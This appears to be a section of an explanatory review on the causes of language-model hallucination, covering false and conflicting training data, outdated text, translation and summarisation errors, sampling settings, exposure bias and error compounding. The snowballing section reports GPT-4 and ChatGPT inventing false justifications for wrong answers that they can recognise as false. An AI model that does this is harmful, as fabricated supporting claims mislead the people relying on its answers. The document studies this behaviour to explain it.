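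False text can also cause errors that it doesn't contain. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one at least 95.8% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then had each model answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and used a fixed rule to pick the capital from eight options based on the answers. With Gemma 2 9B, this method picked the right capital 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. Picks of the false capital accounted for only 10 of the 26 points lost. The other 16 points went to cities that the false statements had never called the country's capital, because some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and others fitted the false one, so the combined answers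 led to a third city.

Standard benchmarks can easily miss this damage. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a model lost 4.39 points after training on false capitals. A copy trained on true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, a difference that was not statistically significant. Few MMLU questions depend on the altered facts, so the drop mostly reflected the side effects of extra training. Churina and colleagues found that scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment barely changed in most conditions, although scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply.

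Later training does not necessarily remove a falsehood either. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the affected countries, the models gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true capitals did correct the direct answers.

### Sources that disagree

When sources contradict one another, the majority has a strong advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on whether the mistaken sources agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

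Krestnikov compared the probability of the right solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that could have appeared. A model that copied the frequencies in its text would give the right solution 50%. A model with 86 million weights gave it 59% when the errors were random and 49%, after allowing for differences in length, when they followed one consistent false rule. Larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, showed the same contrast. The smallest models showed no preference for the right solution in this text, even when the errors were random.

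The model favored the false rule once that rule produced most of the solutions. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it produced 80%. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every right solution, the 86-million-weight model still gave the right one 36%, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies in the training data.

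This matters for real text because independent mistakes usually differ from one another, while copies of a rumour all repeat the same mistake. Krestnikov also rewrote Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and mixed them with the originals in equal proportion. The models showed no preference for the true paragraphs.

Krestnikov suspected that models favour correct solutions because a single correct rule is easier to compress than many unrelated errors. Two experiments failed to support this. In a third, the preference depended on whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. The models were small and the problems artificial, so the size of the effect may differ in a commercial model.

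The apparent reliability of a source also has some influence on which of two conflicting versions a model assigns a higher probability to. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five biographies in one style gave one set of details and five in another style gave a conflicting set. The researchers then checked which version the model assigned the higher probability to, with a score of 50% meaning no preference.

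| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

Li and colleagues propose that models learn to prefer sources that tend to agree with the rest of the text. They attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how often other biographies supported each group. When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. When one group had more support, the model favoured that group's claims even about new people, for whom neither version had a majority. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a similar result with invented tags marking a reliable and an unreliable source. A model's preference for a source therefore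 also seems to depend partly on how often the majority has supported that source before.

Training on a contradiction can leave both versions in the weights. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models on conflicting biographies and examined each layer's prediction. GPT-2 XL's certainty about its answer rose steadily until about layer 40 of 48, then fell. In a copy trained on only one version of each biography, certainty rose through the final layer. The researchers conclude that separate parts of the network may store the competing facts. This could explain why a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

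### Text that was true when written

A page can be accurate when written and false by the time a model learns from it. Suppose a corpus covers ten years, and a country raised its retirement age from 65 to 67 at the start of the tenth. If each year produced the same number of pages on the subject, 90% of them give the age as 65. Most pages don't mention a date near the figure, so the model minimizes its loss by giving 65 a probability of 90% after "The retirement age is". With greedy decoding, it would then always output 65. Developers usually shuffle the pretraining text, so the newer pages don't come last and have no special influence.

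A date in the question can help if the model has learned which answer goes with which period. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on local units that were merged into others in Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Most of the models that knew of the reform gave outdated answers to a plain question but new ones when the question named the reform. With no date in the prompt, 12 of the 16 models gave only the old answer 89 to 100% of the time.

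The other four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave only the old answer 6 to 70% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the system prompt lowered this to between 0 and 38%. These results show that a model can give the old answer even when it has learned the current one. The researchers suggest that older text outweighs newer text in the training data, but they did not measure this, so other causes remain possible.

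A model's knowledge of a subject can also end before its developer's stated cutoff date. *Dated Data* (2024) calls the actual end date the "effective cutoff" and notes that it can differ between sources. For example, someone might ask for tax advice from a model whose stated cutoff is 2023 but whose copy of the tax code dates from 2022. People have also had little time to write about events from the last few months before any cutoff, as with the recent papers in Naser's test.

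Asking a model for its training cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a model may give a date that is too early and yet make up events from long after its training ended. The same paper describes a model that based health advice on outdated, less protective thresholds without expressing doubt.

### How much faulty data explain

Models trained on error-free text still hallucinate, so errors in the text can only add to the rate. How much they add depends on the subject. Suppose 20% of questions concern facts missing from the training text, and 3% of the text's statements about the rest are false. A model that guesses wrong on the missing facts and otherwise gives each answer as often as the text does would get about 22% of the questions wrong. Correcting the text would lower this only to 20%. If only 1% of the facts were missing but 10% of the statements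 were false, correcting the text would reduce errors from about 11% to 1%.

Miao and Kearns trained models on film records that contained no errors, and up to about half of the records the models generated were false. Krestnikov's problems, by contrast, follow rules that a model can learn. After training on correct solutions alone, models with 418 million to 3 billion weights assigned 96 to 99% of the probability to the right solution on new problems. When half of the training solutions contained random errors, that share fell to 55 to 57%. For these problems, most of the probability on wrong solutions came from the faulty text.

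*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) searched training corpora for the sources of models' errors. When models wrote code that imported nonexistent software packages, 38 to 72% of the package names appeared in the corpora, depending on the model. But many of these names came from text that was accurate in its own setting. Some were modules inside one programmer's project, and others were old package names or function names.

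Other errors had different origins. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Models also named the wrong university for US senators, even though the right one was often in the corpus. Only one of the models, OLMo, had public training data, so the searches for the others used public corpora that may differ from their actual training data.

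A search like this can overstate or understate the role of faulty data. A false statement found in the corpus may not have caused the error, and a search for "13 arrests for arson" would probably find nothing, even though Tian and Rizoiu's false posts caused that answer.

To separate the causes in a real model, researchers would need to do two full pretraining runs on the same amount of text. They would use the ordinary corpus for one, and for the other they would correct every false, contradictory or outdated statement about a chosen set of facts. The errors that disappeared in the second run would be due to faulty data, and the rest would have other causes. Ravichander and colleagues also call for experiments that test how including particular data affects particular hallucinations.

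Asking the same question many times takes much less work but gives weaker evidence. A model that has learned one false statement should tend to repeat it. A model that is guessing at a missing fact may change its answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. But contradictory sources can also make answers vary, and a strong association can make a model repeat the same wrong answer even when its training text contains no false statements.

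## Why do translation and summarisation systems add things the source does not say?

A system that translates or summarises has a source text to work from, so it has less need to recall facts, but it can still write things the source doesn't support. Researchers studied this problem years before ChatGPT, mainly in neural machine translation, where a network learns from sentences paired with human translations. The network's encoder processes the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation one token at a time, predicting each token from the source and the tokens already written. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the network learns to make the human translation probable.

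### Unfamiliar text

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on different kinds of text and had each translate "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"). A neural system trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on software text wrote "Switches to paused". An older phrase-based system, which assembles translations from stored phrase pairs, wrote "Schaue by dich around". The leftover German words make it clear that this translation failed, but the neural systems' sentences look normal.

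Too little training data had a similar effect. An English-to-Spanish system trained on about 400,000 words translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With about 6 million words, the translation was nearly right, except that "Republican" became "Syrian".

In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) measured how often this happens. They trained a transformer on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested it on medical text and four other kinds of text. One author judged 100 translations of each kind of text without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the source's meaning. The transformer's hallucination rate was 2% on medical text and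 averaged 35% on the other kinds. A phrase-based system had rates of 1% on medical text and 4% on the others. The human translations also had a rate of 2%, so the transformer's rate on medical text was about as low as this test could show.

Müller and colleagues describe the decoder as a language model of English that also receives a representation of the source. Unlike a phrase-based system, it does not have to account for every source word. If the source is unlike anything in the training data, a decoder trained on medical text may in effect ignore it and write a typical medical sentence. Their system translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as a statement that kidney disease did not significantly affect pharmacokinetic parameters.

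### One inserted token

Familiar text can also trigger hallucinations. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) generated them deliberately in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. According to *Hallucination*, a set of online study notes on the paper, they took sentences that a system translated reasonably well, inserted one extra token and translated them again. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if it had almost no words in common with the old one.

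According to the notes, this worked on 73% of test sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations and outputs the most probable complete one. A small transformer, a newer design than the main system, hallucinated on 15%. The researchers tried hundreds of different tokens, so these rates show how many sentences were vulnerable to at least one of them. A typical typing error would be much less likely to cause a hallucination.

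Adding sentences with extra tokens to the training data significantly reduced the problem. But this reportedly protected the system mainly against the kinds of tokens and positions it had trained on, so the cause seems similar to that of the errors on unfamiliar text.

### Memorised and mismatched pairs

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes hallucinations triggered by a small change to the source text from natural ones, which occur without any change, and proposes a separate cause for each.

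One group of researchers suspected that small changes to a source sentence cause hallucinations mostly when the model has memorised that sentence. To measure memorisation, they trained ten models on random subsets of 160,000 German–English pairs. A pair counted as strongly memorised if models translated it much better when it had been in their training data. They then inserted common tokens at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 random others. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and in one of the others.

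One highly memorised sentence was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". A model that has learned such a pair as a whole may have little else to rely on when the sentence changes. But memorised sentences also tend to be odd, which could make them fragile for other reasons. The gap also depends on how translation quality is measured, and it shrank to 8 sentences against 4 when only exact matches with the human translation counted.

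Raunak and colleagues suspected that natural hallucinations come from training pairs of unrelated sentences. Such pairs occur in translation data because developers collect much of it automatically from the web. The researchers added 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the resulting data, in different patterns, and tested each model on the same 21 sentences.

| Mismatched pairs added | Hallucinations, German to English | Hallucinations, English to German |
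|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Different sources, different translations | 7 | 3 |
| Different sources, the same 21 translations repeated | 9 | 2 |
| The same 21 sources repeated, different translations | 16 | 10 |

The type of error depended on the pattern of mismatches. When the same translations recurred, 10 of the 11 hallucinations were exact copies of training sentences. When the same sources recurred with different translations, the models wrote repetitive loops, such as a meaningless sentence about the US that used "has been in the past" twice. The last row counts only these loops, and its 21 test sentences were the repeated sources.

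This is causal evidence because the researchers added the mismatches themselves, but it comes from only 21 sentences and a large amount of bad data. The damage would not have shown up in a standard test, because on ordinary test sentences the models scored within about 0.4 points of the clean model on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation.

Developers often train a new translation system on the output of an older one, a method called distillation, which can multiply hallucinations. An automatic detector flagged 41 likely hallucinations in Raunak and colleagues' original training data. When a model trained on that data translated the same sentences, the detector flagged 120. The count rose to 688 for a model trained on recurring wrong translations.

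Distillation increases hallucination more in some cases than in others. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), new models trained on several of the older model's translations of each sentence usually hallucinated less than those trained on one. The exception was English-to-Bambara translation, where the older model was particularly poor.

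### References that contain more than the source

A training pair can also teach a model to add content even when both texts are accurate. Suppose a table lists a person's name as Ida Morrow, her birth year as 1931 and her occupation as painter. The biography paired with it reads "Ida Morrow (born 1931) is a painter known for her portraits." The biography is true, but the table doesn't mention portraits. Researchers call this source-reference divergence, meaning that the reference, the human-written text the model learns to produce, contains facts missing from the source.

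Suppose that half of the painters' biographies in the training data name a speciality, the ten possible specialities are equally common, and the tables never list them. The loss is lowest if the model names a speciality half the time and gives each of the ten the same probability. A model that samples from these probabilities would name the wrong speciality in 45% of its biographies. A model that named a speciality only 1% of the time would have an average loss of 2.31 on the choice of whether to name one, compared with 0.69 for the model that does so half the time. Training therefore pushes the model away from writing biographies that contain only what the table supports.

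This divergence was a familiar problem in generating text from tables. In 2019, Dhingra and colleagues published a metric that compares the generated text with the table as well as the reference.

### News summaries

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in news summaries. Its dataset uses journalists' one-sentence introductions to BBC articles as summaries. For 500 articles, trained annotators checked the journalists' summaries and those of four models. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported by the article.

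| Writer of the summary | Misstates the article | Adds outside content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Recurrent network | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

The models added outside content no more often than the journalists did, as we would expect if they learned to do this from the data. But the journalists knew the facts they added, while the models usually lacked such knowledge. Annotators unanimously judged only about one in nine of the pretrained transformer's summaries with unsupported content to be true. That was still the best result among the models, probably because pretraining had taught it more about the world.

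Divergence does not explain why the models misstated the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. One article said that Zac Goldsmith had won a vote to be a candidate for mayor of London and that his main rival was likely to be Sadiq Khan. The transformer without pretraining wrote that "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" had become the candidate. It used names and terms from the article but mixed up the two politicians' roles.

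These rates are probably higher than for summaries in general, because an introduction often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites an earlier analysis by Falke and colleagues, who found hallucinated content in 25% of summaries from state-of-the-art systems.

### Conversations based on a document

Some dialogue models added unsupported content more often than the human responses they were trained on. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets in which crowdworkers had to chat using a supplied passage. Two linguists judged 200 human responses from each dataset and 200 responses from each model trained on it. The table shows how many were at least partly unsupported by the passage.

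| Dataset | Humans | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

With samples of 200, gaps of less than about 9 percentage points could be due to chance. GPT-2 clearly exceeded the human rate on all three datasets, but DoHA, which attends to the passage and the conversation separately, did so only on TopicalChat. Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons for the increase, including random sampling and too much reliance on the model's own earlier words, but did not test them.

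More than half of the unsupported human responses expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Few people would call a response like "I love that film" false, so these rates overstate how often the responses were factually wrong.

CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with extra training signals that steer it towards statements the source supports. On Wizard of Wikipedia, these signals more than halved GPT-2's hallucination rate, but 42% of CTRL's responses were supported but unhelpful, often because they copied large parts of the source passage.

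### How much the decoder uses the source

Both the translation errors and the invented summary details could come from a decoder that relies too little on the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured this reliance in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method takes the score of a predicted token and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed. The total stays the same at every step, so the shares of the source and of the words already written always add up to 100%.

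In ordinary translation, the source's share of the influence on each new word falls gradually as the translation gets longer. Replacing the start of a translation with words from an unrelated sentence made this share fall sharply at every later position, even when only one word was replaced. Models trained on more sentence pairs, from 1 million up to 30 million, relied more on the source, which fits the finding that systems trained on little data ignore it.

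The source's share also rose with a training method that scores whole translations the model has written. Wang and Sennrich had already found that this method reduces hallucination.

Voita and colleagues forced the models into this state with random words and did not study hallucinations that arose naturally. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) studied natural hallucinations in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. They flagged translations in which the source's share was low, and this detected the most severe hallucinations twice as accurately as earlier methods that used only the translation model itself.

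A low share describes what happens during a hallucination but doesn't explain how the model came to neglect the source. Mismatched training pairs may be one cause. When a translation is unrelated to its source, the source doesn't help predict it, so training on such pairs rewards the decoder for relying on its own earlier words.

### Large models and languages with little data

The early experiments used small systems that translated between two languages. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested M2M-100, a family of translation models trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs in 100 languages. Hallucination was worst in languages with little training data and in translation out of English, with natural hallucination rates well above 10% in some cases.

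They also repeated the perturbation test with misspellings, wrong capital letters and inserted tokens. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, hallucinated in four of the seven languages with little training data and in none of the five with plenty. A model with only 330 million weights, distilled from it on equal amounts of text for each language pair, hallucinated less often in languages with little or moderate data. Larger models trained on the same data rarely corrected a smaller model's hallucinations, but models trained on different data often did, which suggests that the training data is a major cause.

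Large language models make different errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes added text, drifted from the source or did not translate at all. One reply was that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. Sampling again fixed almost all of these errors, so the models could usually translate the sentences they had got wrong.

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that natural hallucinations are very rare in translations by large language models. Preference training aimed at them cut them by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages that the training had not covered. So large a reduction suggests that the models were already able to translate those sentences.

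The remaining errors in well-resourced languages can be hard to spot. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) studied text that large language models added to translations at a commercial translation company. One English sentence warned about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation named North Korea. The guess is plausible and resembles the background facts that journalists add to summaries, but a translator shouldn't make it. Repetitive loops also still occur, and in one Italian example the word "aspetta" ("wait") repeats dozens of times. The researchers selected their examples, so the examples can't show how common each kind of error is.

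Hallucination rates are also hard to compare with older ones because the definition has widened. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), for example, counts refusals and output in the wrong language as hallucinations.

Mismatched pairs probably matter less for large language models than they did for translation systems, because these models can learn to translate from ordinary text in many languages. Source-reference divergence could still affect them in post-training. If someone writing an example summary adds facts they know that aren't in the article, the example trains the model to do the same.

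Lack of data remains a serious cause. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that large language models often hallucinated when translating from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. In many cases, the models invented the entire translation of a set of medical conversations. Many of the inventions had religious themes, possibly because religious texts make up much of the translated material in small languages. If so, this is the same kind of error as "Take heed of your own souls".

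Models also add unsupported content when they answer questions about a text they have been given. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five open models in European languages. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, put unsupported content in up to 60% of its answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. Larger models generally did better, but error rates were consistently higher in languages with less data. The study counted errors with detectors trained on artificial hallucinations, so the exact rates are less certain than the differences between languages.

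## Do random sampling and earlier mistakes produce false statements?

Training determines the probabilities a model assigns, and software then turns those probabilities into an answer. This step could add more errors, because the software usually picks tokens at random and every later token depends on the ones already picked.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Software can change a model's probabilities before drawing from them. Temperature, $T$, divides the network's score for every token before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A token with original probability $p_i$ then has the probability

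$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and sampling becomes greedy decoding as $T$ approaches 0. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities.

Nucleus sampling discards the least probable tokens. As *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines it, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens, $N$, whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$, such as 0.9. It then rescales the probabilities of those tokens to sum to one:

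$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in N} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in N$$

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling. Its experiments showed that searching for the most probable text produces bland writing and repetitive loops. Sampling from all the tokens often produces incoherent text, because the model's probabilities for its many unlikely tokens are unreliable.

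How much sampling settings matter depends on the probability the model gives the true answer. Suppose a model answers a question about a birthday with one token per date, giving the true date a probability of 40% and sixty wrong dates 1% each. Greedy decoding always outputs the true date, but sampling at temperature 1 outputs it only 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives the true date a weight of 0.16 and the wrong dates a total weight of 60 × 0.0001, or 0.006. After rescaling, the model outputs the true date 96% of the time.

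If the model has learned nothing about the person and gives all 365 dates the same probability, changing the temperature leaves them equal. Nucleus sampling removes some dates, but it is as likely to remove the true one as any other.

Greedy decoding does worst when the model's most probable answer is wrong. In the example of the invented country Velland, a weakly learned link gave the true capital, Harn, a probability of 40% and Port Sella 60%, so greedy decoding would always answer Port Sella.

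| Setting | True date 40%, sixty wrong dates 1% each | 365 equal dates | Harn 40%, Port Sella 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0.3% on average | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 96% | 0.3% | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 40% | 0.3% | 40% |
| Temperature 2 | 10% | 0.3% | 45% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 44% | 0.3% | 40% |

Random sampling adds errors only where the model already assigns the highest probability to the true answer. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, leaves temperature out of its methods for reducing hallucination because lowering it makes answers more repeatable but cannot fix missing, outdated or wrong associations in the weights.

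Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer when that answer spans several tokens. Suppose a model gives 3 March a probability of 30% and ten dates in July 7% each, and writes the month first. July has 70% in total, so greedy decoding writes "July" and ends on a date with only a 7% probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) shows from the chain rule that sampling one token at a time instead produces each whole text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, so 3 March would appear in 30% of answers.

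One can draw many answers from a model and keep the most common. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result in which this method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

### Measurements with and without randomness

The clearest evidence that sampling adds errors comes from older base models. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) tested five models by having them continue 16,000 short prompts. It counted a name in a continuation as an error if the relevant Wikipedia article did not contain it. The table gives the error rates for true prompts.

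| Model size (weights) | Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% |

Greedy decoding cut the largest model's error rate by more than a third. Nearly two thirds of the errors therefore had some other cause.

The comparison also makes greedy decoding look better than it is, because its output is more repetitive. Repeated text introduces no new names, so it gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. The largest model's repetition rate was 15.9% with greedy decoding and 0.1% with nucleus sampling. After a sentence about a symptom of lung cancer, for example, greedy decoding kept repeating the same American Cancer Society estimate.

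Recent question-answering tests mostly show smaller effects. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) scored how closely answers matched a reference text. Most models' scores moved by 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1, but Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found a much larger effect. Accuracy fell steadily in all five models they tested as they raised the temperature to 2, and small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But they used only questions that each model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy could only fall. They also tested temperatures well above 1, which make unlikely tokens more probable than the model does.

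The largest test of temperature, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. It tested 35 open-weight models on questions about computer-generated documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. But when questions asked about things that were not in the documents, one of the higher temperatures produced the fewest invented answers in 53% of combinations.

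That conclusion is doubtful, because it compares temperature 0 with the best of three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would win about 75% of the time by chance, so 53% is weak evidence against temperature 0. Temperature also had little effect on accuracy. With the shortest documents, a model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points. One clear drawback of temperature 0 was that models fell into endless loops far more often with long documents.

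Lee's results may differ from the newer ones because the tasks and training differ. A model continuing a text can plausibly mention many names, while a factual question leaves fewer options. Post-training can also concentrate probability on one answer, so that sampling rarely picks another.

### Trained on human text, run on its own

Even without randomness, an early mistake can lead to later ones. During training with teacher forcing, a model predicts each token from preceding text that people wrote. When it generates text, it predicts from its own output, which may contain errors unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained this way may rely too heavily on the preceding words, because during training they never included its own mistakes.

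Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this contributes to hallucination. They trained German-to-English systems on medical text and tested them on software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They then continued the training with Minimum Risk Training, in which the model writes several translations, $\tilde y$, of a source sentence, $x$, and the loss depends on how far each one differs from the human translation, $y$:

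$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\tilde y} P(\tilde y \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

Training a model to give less probability to its own bad translations lowers this risk, because the model learns from text it wrote itself. On unfamiliar kinds of text, this training cut hallucinations from 35% to 29% of translations in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. Before this training, a system translated a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a typical line from a medicine leaflet.

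Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the original system gave to each token in correct translations of the unfamiliar text and in random medical sentences of the same length. The system gave the correct translations clearly higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that, the probabilities were about the same, so once a translation has started wrongly, later tokens barely lower its score relative to a correct one. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap between the correct and unrelated sentences.

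This also explains why a more thorough search can make hallucination worse. When beam search keeps more partial translations, one that begins wrongly is more likely to remain long enough to score well.

| Partial translations kept | Hallucinations, original system | Hallucinations, after Minimum Risk Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy decoding) | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

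The extra training removed at most about a fifth of the hallucinations, so exposure bias is a partial cause. Some of that reduction may have another cause, since the method also changes what the loss rewards. Wang and Sennrich note that other researchers think the field has overstated the role of accumulating errors. Today's assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning, which scores text the model itself has written, so they should be less affected by exposure bias than a system trained only on human text.

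### Mistakes that snowball

A model can also make a mistake and then add false claims to justify it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? The numbers lay between 1,000 and 20,000, and all of them were prime.
- Has any US senator represented this state and attended this college? None had.
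- Does a series of flights connect these two cities? The prompt listed 12 flights among 14 cities, and no series connected the two.

GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT 98.4%, so they nearly always answered before giving reasons. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.9%. Whenever they were wrong, they added a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

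Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these false claims. But the low accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design. All the questions in a set had the same answer, so a model that tended to call large numbers composite would fail nearly the whole set, whereas random guessing would score 50%. The share of rejected claims may also be somewhat too high. The right answer to all of the paper's example follow-up questions is no, which would favour a model that tends to answer no.

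Zhang and colleagues attribute the first mistake to the network having to choose between "Yes" and "No" in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Testing whether a number is prime, or tracing a route through a list of flights, takes a number of sequential steps that grows with the size of the problem. Earlier theoretical work showed, assuming standard but unproven conjectures, that a transformer cannot solve such problems in one pass once they are large enough.

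After a model gives a wrong answer, that answer stays in the context, and in ordinary text the sentences after a "No" give reasons for it. According to Sun and colleagues, the wrong statement becomes part of the input and strengthens the association with further false output.

Random sampling plays little part here. The main tests used greedy decoding, and the results were similarly bad at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9.

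The models made far fewer errors when they reasoned before answering. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models got every senator question right and made errors on at most 10% of the questions about primes and 30% of those about flights. But a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to more false statements. For example, ChatGPT wrote that one city had three onward flights when it had two, and then named a third that didn't exist. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, it had made a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately.

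Models trained to reason write out intermediate steps by default, so they no longer have to start with an answer. A false step can still make the answer wrong if later text doesn't correct it.

### Does accuracy decay with length?

If any token can go wrong and nothing repairs it, long answers seem bound to fail. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture given at Harvard while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, put this into a formula. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

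$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an independent error probability of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. He repeated that such models are "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says this decay is why language models hallucinate, but calls the independence of the errors "a very strong assumption".

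*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token has the same error probability, errors are independent, and no later token can repair an earlier mistake.

A weaker version of the formula needs none of them. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ is the first mistake, given that everything before it is right. The chance that the answer contains no mistake is then exactly

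$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

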